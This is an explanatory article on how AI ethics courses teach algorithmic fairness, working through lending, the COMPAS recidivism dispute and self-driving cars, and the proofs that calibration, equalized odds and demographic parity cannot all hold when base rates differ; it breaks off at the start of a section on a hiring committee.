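# Fairness case studies in AI ethics teaching: lending, recidivism scores, self-driving cars and the competing definitions of fairness

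## The three cases and the terms for comparing them

Algorithmic fairness studies whether decisions based on a computer model's predictions treat people fairly. The model typically learns from records of past cases, such as old loans and whether the borrowers repaid them, then gives each new case a score. Universities teach the subject mostly in AI ethics courses, where the examples are often the same three: a bank's decision on a loan, a risk score called COMPAS that American courts use, and a self-driving car that cannot avoid endangering someone. People who agree on all the facts of a case can still disagree about whether the system is fair, because they hold different definitions of fairness, some of which conflict. Most of the debate is about protected groups, meaning people who share a trait, such as race or sex, that is a suspect or unlawful basis for unequal treatment.

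In the lending case, a bank decides whether to approve an application and at what interest rate. Carnegie Mellon's *Fairness*, a chapter of a course textbook, uses mortgages as its example. If the borrower repays, the bank earns interest and fees; if the borrower defaults, the bank can lose a great deal, especially when the home has fallen in value. Approving someone who defaults therefore mainly costs the bank, while refusing someone who would have repaid harms the applicant, for whom home ownership may be the main route to building wealth. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey of the field, adds the less obvious harm that the model may approve a sound applicant at so high a rate that the payments push the borrower towards default. The American case also involves redlining, the practice by which banks refused loans or charged more in certain neighbourhoods.

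COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) estimates how likely a person is to commit another offence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, it bases its scores on answers to a series of questions and does not use race, and officials in many US states and localities use it to help with bail, sentencing and parole decisions. A judge or parole board still makes the decision. If the score is too high, someone who would not have reoffended may wait for trial in jail or serve a longer sentence. If it is too low, someone goes free and harms a new victim. The case became well known after the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that the first kind of error fell more heavily on Black defendants.

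The self-driving car fits the pattern less well. In the popular version, the car can no longer stop, and each remaining path endangers a different person, either a pedestrian or the car's own passenger. Engineers and their employers set the car's behaviour in general terms long before the event, and nobody at the scene decides anything. This version involves no error, because the car detects everyone correctly and the dispute is about how to distribute harm. Errors arise when the pedestrian detector fails. If it misses a person, the car may hit them. If it reports a person who isn't there, the car brakes unnecessarily and puts its passengers and the drivers behind at risk. A detector that missed members of one group more often than another would raise much the same question as a loan model.

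### How standard the cases are

The most direct evidence, now a little old, comes from *More Than "If Time Allows"* (2020), for which Garrett, Beard and Fiesler coded the syllabi of 31 standalone AI ethics courses at 22 US universities. They found bias in 87% of the syllabi and named COMPAS among the examples instructors commonly used for it. Automation and robots appeared in 71%. In discussing that topic, the researchers mention the decisions self-driving cars must make and cite the Moral Machine, an MIT website where visitors choose whom such a car should spare. They do not claim that the sample is representative. The standalone syllabi came from a crowdsourced list, which probably favours instructors who are active on social media. The study also covered 20 technical AI courses with some ethics content, most of which left that content to the last two classes.

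More recent work supports this, though it gives less detail about particular cases. Hooper (2026), in *Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education*, coded 24 syllabi from 2023 to 2025. Of the 127 topics that dealt with current applications, 112 concerned social effects, a category that includes bias. In *AI ethics education* (2025), Wiese, Patil and colleagues reviewed published teaching experiments from 2018 to early 2023. Bias was the second most common topic, after the general risk of harm, and instructors often used case studies. Self-driving cars are also still taught. Georgia Tech includes "Self-Driving Cars and Algorithmic Morality" among its contemporary teaching cases, and Estrada's AI ethics syllabus (2024) gives one lesson to autonomous weapons and vehicles.

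Most of this evidence is American. Javed, Nasir and colleagues assembled a wider sample for *Get Out of the BAG!* (2023), but 116 of its 166 courses, drawn from 105 universities, were still North American. Computer science departments taught 71 of the 166 and law departments 5, which may affect how much law students learn alongside the statistics. For *AI Ethics Education in India* (2025), Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi read 3,395 computing syllabi from leading Indian engineering institutions and found substantive AI ethics content in 75, or 2.21%. About 60% of those 75 gave it a single session, and 18%, or thirteen or fourteen courses, covered algorithmic bias and fairness. The cases are therefore standard in dedicated AI ethics courses, but many computing students never take one.

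Lending's place in teaching is harder to document because none of these surveys lists it as a common example, but it does appear in teaching materials. Mortgage applications are the running example in Carnegie Mellon's spring 2025 lecture slides and in its textbook. Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt chose loans for *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an interactive page where readers adjust a bank's cut-off score and see who gets credit. Researchers' use of lending data probably helps keep the example in use. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counted 37 studies that used German Credit, a standard set of loan records, and 30 that used the COMPAS data. The COMPAS records also appear in classroom software such as *dsld* (2024), a package for teaching statistics.

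### The prediction table

Nearly every definition of fairness in these courses compares rates, all calculated from one small table. Suppose a risk tool scores 100 defendants from one invented group. It gives 20 of them a 10% chance of rearrest, 40 of them a 40% chance, and the other 40 an 80% chance. Suppose the scores are accurate, so police later rearrest 2 people from the first set, 16 from the second and 32 from the third. The court treats anyone who scores 50% or more as high risk. The score at which the decision changes, here 50%, is called the threshold.

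| | Rearrest | No rearrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (predicted positive) | 32 true positives | 8 false positives | 40 |
| Low risk (predicted negative) | 18 false negatives | 42 true negatives | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The rates follow by division.

| Rate | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of the group for whom the event occurs | 50/100 | 50% |
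| Positive rate | share of the group with a positive prediction | 40/100 | 40% |
| False positive rate | among people without the event, the share predicted to have it | 8/50 | 16% |
| False negative rate (for detectors, the miss rate) | among people with the event, the share predicted not to have it | 18/50 | 36% |
| True positive rate | among people with the event, the share predicted to have it | 32/50 | 64% |
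| Positive predictive value | among people predicted to have the event, the share for whom it occurs | 32/40 | 80% |

Readers tend to confuse two fractions that have different denominators. The false positive rate is the share of the 50 people with no rearrest whom the tool flagged. The other fraction is the share of the 40 flagged people who had no rearrest, which is 8/40, or 20%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mistakenly defines the false positive rate as the second fraction. The mistake matters because, when two groups have different base rates, one fraction can be higher in the first group while the other is higher in the second.

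All the error figures also depend on the threshold, even when the people and their scores stay the same. If the court lowers the threshold to 30%, the tool flags 80 people, and police rearrest 48 of them. The false negative rate drops from 36% to 4%, the false positive rate rises from 16% to 64%, and the positive predictive value falls to 60%.

"Positive" means that the model predicts the event. In court the event is rearrest, so a positive prediction counts against the person, whereas in lending it is usually repayment, and a positive prediction helps the applicant. If the same table described 100 loan applicants, the bank would approve 40, of whom 32 repay and 8 default, and refuse 60, of whom 18 would have repaid. The 8 false positives would mostly hurt the bank, and the individuals harmed would be the 18 false negatives, who were refused loans they would have repaid. The courtroom rule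 that false positives hurt the person is therefore wrong for this lending example. Some credit models predict default instead, which reverses the labels. A real bank couldn't fill in the bottom row of the table, because the people it refuses have no loan to repay.

### Three definitions for groups

Definitions of group fairness require some rate to be the same in two or more groups. Let *A* be a person's group, and let *Y* be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. *S* is the score, from 0 to 1, and *D* is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. Then P(*D* = 1 | *A* = a) is the share of group a with a positive prediction.

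Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups, whatever the later outcomes:

P(*D* = 1 | *A* = a) = P(*D* = 1 | *A* = b)

A second group would match the invented one if the tool also flagged 40% of its members. The formula does not include *Y*. It works for both courts and banks because groups that receive unfavorable decisions at equal rates also receive favorable ones at equal rates.

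Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, so it takes two equations:

P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *A* = a) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *A* = b)

P(*D* = 0 | *Y* = 1, *A* = a) = P(*D* = 0 | *Y* = 1, *A* = b)

In this example, the second group would need rates of 16% and 36%. Equal opportunity, in the machine-learning sense, is the half of this rule that applies to people who merit the favourable decision. For a bank, these are the applicants who would repay, and equal opportunity means that the same share of them get loans in each group, 64% in the example. For a court, they are the defendants who would not reoffend, so equal opportunity means that the false positive rate is the same in each group.

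Calibration requires that, at each score, the event occurs at the rate the score states, in every group:

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = s, *A* = a) = s, for every score s and every group a

The invented group's scores are calibrated by construction, since police rearrest 2 of the 20 people scored at 10%, 16 of the 40 at 40% and 32 of the 40 at 80%. A second group's scores are also calibrated if its rearrest rates match them, however many members have each score. Predictive parity is a related but coarser criterion that covers only people above the threshold and requires equal positive predictive values across groups. Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity. If the flagged members of another group all had accurate scores of 60%, that group's positive predictive value would be 60%, compared with 80% in the invented group.

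Hutchinson and Mitchell observe in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) that calibration does not depend on the threshold, so one can treat it as a property of the model itself. Demographic parity and equalized odds, as defined above, describe the model as used at a particular threshold. Theorists often prefer versions that don't depend on a threshold, and Matsui Smola and Smola use three in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026). "Independence" requires equal positive rates across groups at every threshold, and "separation" requires equal error rates at every threshold. "Sufficiency" requires that a given score correspond to the same event rate in each group, even if that rate differs from the score.

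A worked example in *M57*, a 2026 course module from Dalhousie University, shows how the tests can give different results. It supplies prediction tables for 100 applicants from each of two regions, which produce the following rates.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Positive rate | 60% | 45% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 37.5% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 25% |
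| Positive predictive value | 67% | 33% |

The error rates in the two regions are within five percentage points of each other, but the positive predictive value, the share of positive predictions that are correct, is twice as high in region A as in region B. Demographic parity fails because the rates of positive predictions differ by 15 percentage points. Students can't check calibration because the tables record decisions but not scores.

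American test designers ran into this conflict half a century ago. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 put hiring and admissions tests under scrutiny, psychologists tried to define when a test was fair to Black and white candidates. Hutchinson and Mitchell match their proposals to the modern definitions. Thorndike suggested in 1971 that the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, should be equal across groups (in the invented table, 40/50, or 0.8). The same year, Darlington restated the rival rules as conditions on the correlation between group membership and test score. If group and later success correlate at 0.2, and test score and success at 0.5, an earlier rule of Cleary's, close to calibration, requires that correlation to be 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Thorndike's rule requires 0.2, a third rule, close to equalized odds, requires 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and a fourth, close to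 demographic parity, requires zero, so one test can't satisfy all four. Darlington proved that Cleary's rule and Thorndike's agree only when the test predicts success perfectly or when success is uncorrelated with group. In 1973 Cole proposed what is now called equal opportunity. In 1976 Petersen and Novick wrote down equalized odds but did not advocate it; they thought group parity unworkable and wanted selectors to maximise expected social benefit instead. Work on new definitions largely stopped there. In 2001 Cole wrote that some thirty years of research had produced no analysis that could show unequivocally whether a test was fair.

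## The recidivism dispute and why both tests cannot be met

In May 2016 ProPublica charged that COMPAS was racially biased, reopening the question that test designers had left unsettled. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS (now doing business as equivant), answered that the tool was fair to both races. The two sides used largely the same records and both got their main figures right, but they disagreed about which fractions to compare. Within a year several researchers had proved that, with these records, a tool of this kind could not have made both sets of fractions equal across the races.

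### ProPublica's count

COMPAS has 22 scales, and courts mostly use two, one for the risk of any new offence and one for the risk of a violent offence. Each gives a score from 1 to 10, which Northpointe labels low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10). The scores are deciles, which rank a defendant against a reference population, so a 7 does not mean a 70% chance of reoffending. The company keeps its formula secret, so outsiders know only some of the inputs. *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2016) reports more than 100 factors, including age, sex and criminal history. Northpointe later objected to a similar count of 137, saying in its *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018) that most of those items concern a person's needs and play no part in the risk score.

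ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) explains how its reporters designed their study. They chose Broward County, Florida, because it is large and uses COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them scores for all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014, of whom 11,757 were awaiting trial. The reporters matched these people to court records by name and date of birth. In a check of 400 cases, about 4% of the matches were wrong. The reporters counted a person as a reoffender if police arrested and jailed them for a new offence within two years. This is an imperfect measure of crime, but it is close to the score's target as stated in Northpointe's guide. They did not count traffic tickets, some municipal offences or missed court dates.

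The reporters had two full years of follow-up data for 7,214 people. To turn the ten-point score into a yes-or-no prediction, they counted medium and high scores (5 or more) as "higher risk" because, according to Northpointe's guide, these scores "garner more interest from supervision agencies". These are the counts for Black and white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
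| Did not reoffend, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

They give these rates.

| Rate | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1,901/3,696 = 51.4% | 966/2,454 = 39.4% |
| Positive rate | 2,174/3,696 = 58.8% | 854/2,454 = 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 805/1,795 = 44.8% | 349/1,488 = 23.5% |
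| False negative rate | 532/1,901 = 28.0% | 461/966 = 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369/2,174 = 63.0% | 505/854 = 59.1% |

ProPublica based its case on the two error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled higher risk. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to be labelled low risk. The violence score had similar gaps, with false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. It was also a much weaker predictor, since only 21% of the Black defendants and 17% of the white defendants it flagged went on to commit a violent offence.

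The reporters also checked whether other differences between the groups could explain the pattern. Their regression on 6,172 people used race, age, sex, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended to predict who would get a medium or high score. Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get the higher score. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, ran a similar test on non-reoffenders alone. The odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants before any adjustment and 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and type of charge. So those recorded differences explain only part of the gap. Neither regression shows that the tool penalizes defendants for race itself, because the tool may use inputs that both regressions left out.

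### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* (2016) rejects the finding outright. The company's main objection was that ProPublica had used statistics that don't account for the groups' different base rates. Northpointe compared predictive values instead, because a judge making a decision has only the label and can't know who will reoffend. Among defendants labeled higher-risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend, so by this measure the tool was wrong slightly more often about white defendants.

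Northpointe also argued that the scales were equally accurate for both races, and ProPublica's figures largely support this. The reporters found that the tool ranks a pair of defendants in the right order of risk 62.5% of the time for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) sided with the company in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, after finding that a given score went with the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups.

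ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* (2016) answers several of the company's objections, including that the reporters had inflated the false positive rates by counting medium scores as higher risk. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 and above, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. So the disparity doesn't depend on their choice of cut-off, but whether a higher cut-off makes it better or worse depends on the measure, because the ratio between the rates grew from about two to about three while the gap in percentage points roughly halved.

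Another of ProPublica's answers contains a mistake. It relies on the likelihood ratio, which is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, and the reporters concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Their own table shows the opposite, with 59% of higher-scoring white defendants reoffending and 63% of higher-scoring Black defendants. A likelihood ratio measures how much a label should change the odds, so the final odds also depend on the starting odds. Black defendants started at 1,901 to 1,795, or 1.06, and 1.06 × 1.61 gives odds of 1.70, which is 63%. White defendants started at 0.65, and 0.65 × 2.23 gives 1.45, or 59%. If two groups start from different odds and the same label brings them to about the same final odds, their likelihood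 ratios have to differ, so the ratios are not independent evidence against the tool.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues explained in the *Washington Post* how both sides could be right. They reanalysed about 5,000 of the Broward records and found the score quite informative, since 81% of people with the highest score reoffended, compared with 22% of those with the lowest. At every score, the reoffending rate was also nearly the same for both races. Among defendants who scored 7, for example, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants reoffended. (Strictly, a rank from 1 to 10 isn't a probability and so can't be calibrated, but replacing each rank with its observed reoffending rate would make it so.) But among people in the sample who did not reoffend, 42% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants had medium or high scores.

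They then argued that the second pair of figures follows from the first. If each risk category has the same reoffending rate in both groups, and one group reoffends more overall, then the higher category must contain a larger share of that group and a larger share of its non-reoffenders.

Suppose that, whatever their race, 60% of people with a higher-risk label reoffend and 30% of people with a low-risk label do. For a group of 100 people to have a base rate of 51%, 70 of them must have the higher-risk label, and 28 of those 70 don't reoffend. The whole group has 49 non-reoffenders, so its false positive rate is 28 out of 49, or 57%. In a group of 100 with a base rate of 39%, 30 people have the higher-risk label, and 12 of them don't reoffend. That group has 61 non-reoffenders, so its false positive rate is 20%. This gap is wider than the real one. In ProPublica's table, 35% of Black defendants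 with the low-risk label reoffended, compared with 29% of white defendants. Giving each label exactly the same reoffending rate for both races would have meant flagging more Black defendants and fewer white defendants, which would have increased the disparity that ProPublica objected to.

### An identity that links the rates

Chouldechova reduced the conflict to one equation. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. The number who reoffend is *pN*, and the tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. That makes *pN*(1 − FNR) true positives. If PPV is the positive predictive value, the false positives number (1 − PPV)/PPV times as many. Dividing them by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate, FPR:

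FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any prediction table. For the invented group of 100 defendants, with a base rate of 50%, it gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.64 = 16%, as before. If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are equal, so the ratio of their false positive rates must equal the ratio of their odds *p*/(1 − *p*). In Broward County the ratio of the odds is 1.63, but the other two factors also differed there.

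| Factor | Black defendants | White defendants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*/(1 − *p*) | 1.06 | 0.65 | 1.63 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.72 | 0.52 | 1.38 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% | 1.91 |

If white defendants had the Black group's predictive value and false negative rate, their false positive rate would be 0.649 × 0.588 × 0.720, or about 27.5%. This is 4 points above their actual rate but 17 points below the rate for Black defendants. Most of the gap would therefore remain even if everything else in the equation were the same for both groups.

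This doesn't mean the gap had to be as large as it was. With a predictive value of 80% and a false negative rate of 28% in both groups, the false positive rates would be about 19% and 12%. The ratio would still be 1.63, but far fewer people would be wrongly flagged. The conflict disappears if base rates are equal, or if the predictive value is 100% in both groups, because then neither has any false positives. An imperfect tool could avoid the conflict in this second way if it flagged only people who were certain to reoffend and missed the same share of reoffenders in each group.

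Chouldechova lists three options, each of which lets one measure differ between groups. The first keeps predictive values equal, equalizes false positive rates and lets false negative rates differ. With both predictive values at 59%, lowering the Black group's false positive rate to the white group's 23.5% would mean missing about 68% of Black reoffenders, compared with the 28% COMPAS missed. The second also keeps predictive values equal, but equalizes false negative rates and lets false positive rates differ. If both groups had the white group's false negative rate of 48%, the Black group's false positive rate would still be about 38%. The third equalizes both error rates and lets predictive values differ, for instance by giving each group its own cut-off. Chouldechova thinks this may be preferable in at least some cases. If a tool flagged a quarter of non-reoffenders and half of reoffenders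 in both groups, its predictive values at the Broward base rates would be 68% for Black defendants and 56% for white defendants.

Chouldechova illustrates how the error gap could affect people by imagining a court that gives the maximum sentence to everyone with a higher-risk label and the minimum to everyone else. Among non-reoffenders, the average difference in sentence between the groups is then the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the range of sentences. If sentences range from zero to 12 months, ProPublica's figures imply that Black non-reoffenders would serve about 2.6 months longer on average than white non-reoffenders. The gap in false negative rates implies that Black reoffenders would serve about 2.4 months longer on average than white reoffenders. Real judges have more discretion, but any rule that punishes people more for a higher-risk label pushes sentences in the same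 direction.

### The same conflict for scores

Chouldechova's equation applies to a label with two values. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a similar conflict remains for finer scores, which contain more information and need no threshold. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated in each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who don't. The last two conditions are the counterparts of equal error rates for a score. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect.

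The proof is short. In a calibrated score, the people at each level reoffend at the rate that the score states, so adding up everyone's scores gives the number of people who reoffend. Dividing by the size of the group, the average score equals the base rate *p*. Let *x* be the average score of people who don't reoffend and *y* the average score of people who do. Then

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which rearranges to *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*)

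Both groups must satisfy this equation with the same *x* and *y*. If their base rates differ, so do their odds *p*/(1 − *p*), and the two equations can both hold only when *y* = 1 and *x* = 0. Since no score exceeds 1 or falls below 0, everyone who reoffends must score exactly 1 and everyone else exactly 0. If the base rates are the same, the two equations are identical and put no further limit on the score.

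In the invented group from the previous section, the base rate is 50%, and the average scores of reoffenders (64.4%) and non-reoffenders (35.6%) add up to 100%, as the equation requires. If a second group has a base rate of 40% and its reoffenders also average 64.4%, calibration requires its non-reoffenders to average 0.4/0.6 × 35.6%, or 23.7%. Non-reoffenders in the first group would then score about 12 points higher, on average, than non-reoffenders in the second.

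Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions, but they don't ensure it. Giving everyone the base rate as their score always works in that case, though it is useless for telling people apart. The theorem also applies to a judge who estimates each defendant's risk without any tool, so replacing COMPAS with human judgment would not remove the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues take no position on which condition to drop.

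They also proved an approximate version. A score that nearly satisfies all three conditions requires either nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, and the permitted departure from equality or perfection shrinks to zero as the violations do. Matsui Smola and Smola give a related bound for a calibrated score that passes the *m* most informative checks for equal error rates. Its average distance from the true outcome (0 or 1) is at most 1/√(*m* + 1), divided by the difference in base rates. The bound is loose when base rates are fairly close. Any calibrated score has an average distance of at most one half, so with Broward's 12-point difference the bound adds nothing until *m* reaches about 275.

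### Any two of the three definitions

The theorem shows a conflict between calibration and equal error rates. Adding demographic parity gives two more pairs of definitions, and Matsui Smola and Smola prove the conflicts in all three pairs from the same starting point. These results apply to the versions of the definitions that cover every threshold. When base rates differ, only the following scores satisfy both definitions in a pair.

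| Pair | Scores that satisfy both |
|---|---|
| Calibration and equalized odds | Perfect scores only |
| Calibration and demographic parity | None |
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | Scores unrelated to the outcome |

The first row follows from the proof above, because groups with equal error rates at every threshold also have equal average scores among reoffenders and among non-reoffenders. The second row holds because the average of a calibrated score in each group equals that group's base rate, so groups with different base rates can't have the same distribution of scores.

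The second conflict can disappear at a single threshold. The invented group has 40 people with a score of 80%, and its other 60 people score below 50%. Suppose another group of 100 has 40 people at 60% and 60 people at 20%, and all the scores are accurate. A court that flags everyone at 50% or above flags 40 people in each group. Demographic parity then holds and both sets of scores are calibrated, although the base rates are 50% and 36%. At a threshold of 70%, the court would still flag 40 people in the first group but nobody in the second, so demographic parity would fail.

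The third row needs one more step. A group's positive rate combines the true positive rate of its reoffenders with the false positive rate of its non-reoffenders:

positive rate = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR

If the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are the same in both groups, the shares of each group that the tool flags differ by the difference in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). That is zero only if the base rates are equal or if the tool flags reoffenders and non-reoffenders at the same rate, which would make its predictions no better than chance.

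This conflict prevents a tool from meeting both criteria exactly, but the gap it leaves can be very small. Broward's base rates differ by 12 percentage points. With those rates, the earlier example tool, which flags half of reoffenders and a quarter of non-reoffenders in both groups, would flag 0.12 × 0.25, or 3 percentage points, more of the Black defendants than of the white defendants. The gap for COMPAS was 24 points. Requiring equalized odds would therefore bring a tool close to demographic parity, at least if its accuracy is modest and the groups have fairly similar base rates.

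Matsui Smola and Smola generalize this to decisions that only approximately satisfy either definition. They show that the gap in positive rates plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR), their measure of how informative the decisions are. To see whether decisions on real data can reach this limit, they drew a separate random threshold for each group and searched for the most informative rule at each level of unfairness. They used Californian census data, COMPAS and a standard set of income records. The best rules followed the theoretical limit until they were as informative as decisions with exactly equal error rates can be. Requiring exactly equal error rates made decisions less informative only for the group whose outcomes were easier to predict. For the other group, decisions were as informative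 as any threshold on the score could make them in all 30 combinations of dataset and random split.

### Calibrated scores with equal errors

The theorem prevents one output from meeting both calibration and equalized odds, but it does not rule out meeting each condition with a different output. A court tool often has two outputs, a score and the label derived from it. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, require the score to be calibrated and the label to have equal error rates across groups.

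A calibrated score with the same cut-off for everyone can produce equal error rates more often than the theorems might suggest. For decisions to come from a calibrated score with a cut-off of, say, 54%, at least 54% of the flagged people in each group must reoffend, and fewer than 54% of the others. The rates don't have to match across groups. The tool in the running example meets both requirements at Broward's base rates. Among flagged defendants, 68% of Black defendants and 56% of white defendants reoffend, compared with 41% and 30% among the rest. If each person's score is the reoffending rate for their race and label, every score is accurate, everyone faces the same cut-off, and the error rates are equal across groups.

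How well a tool predicts determines whether it can reach such error rates in both groups, so better data widen the range of solutions. Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to the Broward scores with a cut-off of 54%, the probability that matched the lowest score counted as higher risk. They moved some people at random from their existing COMPAS scores to other score levels, changing the scores as little as possible. The new scores remained calibrated, and the difference in error rates between the races disappeared.

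In the example, equalising the error rates removes predictive parity, which was half of Northpointe's defence. A higher-risk label now means a 68% chance of reoffending for one group and 56% for the other. The method also requires each defendant's race, and because it moves people at random, two defendants of the same race with identical records can get different scores. The error rates are equal only at the cut-off for which the designer built the score. Reich and Vijaykumar can extend this to a range of cut-offs, with some loss of accuracy, but a judge who treats a score of 40% as dangerous would bring the disparity back.

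They also simulated a lender, using survey records of who later managed to pay rent, mortgage and utility bills. The most accurate model approved 79.5% of the more educated applicants who could pay and 66.1% of the less educated applicants who could. Requiring the same approval rate for both groups of applicants who could pay brought it to 72.7% and raised the lender's loss from 0.517 to 0.532 on the study's scale. Keeping the scores calibrated as well did not increase the loss further. The common practice of leaving out sensitive data was worse for both groups and the lender, with approval rates of 60.3% and 51.8% and a loss of 0.591.

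### Longer checklists and changing base rates

Reich and Vijaykumar's scores pass two tests and fail a third. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if the groups' data differ at all, a model that passes every test on a finite list always fails some other test. In their framework, a test compares the average of some quantity in the two groups. For example, if the quantity is 1 for people the tool flags and 0 for everyone else, the test is demographic parity.

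For example, suppose everyone in one group has two prior arrests, while in the other group half the people have none and half have four. The average is two in both, so a check on averages finds no difference. But the share of people with more than three arrests is 0% in the first group and 50% in the second. Adding that share to the list would catch this difference, but the groups could still differ in ways neither check covers. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one applies even when base rates are equal.

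The result is weaker than it may sound, because it treats every difference in the groups' data as possible unfairness. Many such differences are harmless, and deciding which ones matter is a moral question that the mathematics doesn't settle. Matsui Smola and Smola accept this and recommend choosing criteria for the people a particular system affects. The practical problem can also be small. In the COMPAS data, two well-chosen criteria captured so much of the difference between the groups that the remainder was too small to measure. A finite list of criteria is also enough to check a ten-point score for equal error rates, because the score has only nine possible cut-offs.

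All the results so far take base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, people know that an institution will classify them and choose their behaviour accordingly. The base rate then depends partly on the classifier and on what Penn and Patty call the stakes, such as the size of a fine or the length of a sentence. Most earlier models of strategic behaviour let people change only how they look to the classifier, for instance by improving their paperwork. This doesn't change base rates, so the conflict remains.

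Penn and Patty remove the conflict between the two tests in two steps. The institution first adjusts its decisions at random so that both groups have the same true and false positive rates. It then changes the stakes for each group until members of both comply equally often. With equal base rates and equal error rates, the two groups have identical prediction tables, so their predictive values also match.

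The drawback is that the same decision can have different consequences for different groups. Suppose obeying a rule is harder for one group, perhaps because its members live further from the office where they must report. The same fine will then persuade fewer of them to comply. To equalize behaviour, the institution would have to fine them more for the same violation, or reward them more for complying. In some cases no such difference is needed, and Penn and Patty work out the conditions under which this is true. They also point out that governments already vary consequences in this way when they scale fines to income. In a bail court, however, the method could mean that two defendants with the same label face different penalties because of their race.

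## The case for equal error rates

The theorems show that a court has to give something up, and people who defend equalized odds would give up equal predictive values. They argue that nothing a defendant who would not reoffend will do justifies a longer stay in jail, so a higher-risk label burdens that person by mistake. The chance of that mistake should not depend on race, as it did in Broward County. Equalized odds also requires that people who do reoffend be mistakenly labeled lower-risk at equal rates across races, and in Broward County this happened more often to white reoffenders.

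Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, add two practical arguments. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, so the rule never prevents a tool from predicting every case correctly. The rule also requires the tool to do equally well for every group, which gives its makers a reason to collect better data on the group they predict worst.

### Error rates as evidence

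In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that predictive values mainly bear on what an official should believe about a person with a given label, while deciding what to do also requires judging how bad each mistake would be. In one example, a doctor recommends rabies shots for a baby after a bat gets into the house. The doctor thinks infection is very unlikely but recommends the shots because untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror is 75% sure that one man punched another. That is enough to hold the accused man liable in a civil case but not to convict him of a crime, because a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful acquittal.

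The ratio of false positives to false negatives is a rough guide to how a system weighs the two mistakes. Airport security accepts many needless searches to avoid missing one terrorist. Criminal courts, following Blackstone's maxim, would rather free ten guilty people than convict one innocent person. A state that used the airport's balance for Black defendants and Blackstone's for white defendants would be discriminating. The COMPAS figures look a little like this. The false positive rate divided by the false negative rate is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. Hellman's test is whether this ratio is equal across groups, which is weaker than equalized odds. A tool with both error rates at 40% for one group and both at 20% for the other would pass Hellman's test but fail equalized odds.

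Hellman treats a gap in the ratio as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness, because the ratio also depends on how much risk each group contains. Arrest records may overstate reoffending in a group that the police watch more closely. Even accurate records can perpetuate an earlier injustice. If bad schools led more Black pupils to leave early, and a tool counts leaving early as a risk factor, a court that uses the tool treats those people worse because others treated them badly before. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, extends this approach to statistical fairness criteria in general, and attributes their main problems to treating them as necessary or sufficient conditions for fairness.

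The legal scholar Aziz Huq objects that Hellman compares the wrong people. Many victims of violent crime belong to the same racial group as the offender, so Huq would count the benefits of crime control to a minority group as a whole. Hellman replies with the example of an exam that wrongly gives low grades to many well-prepared men. Men who never took the exam may then face less competition for jobs, but that doesn't make the exam fair to the men who took it.

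### A hiring committee

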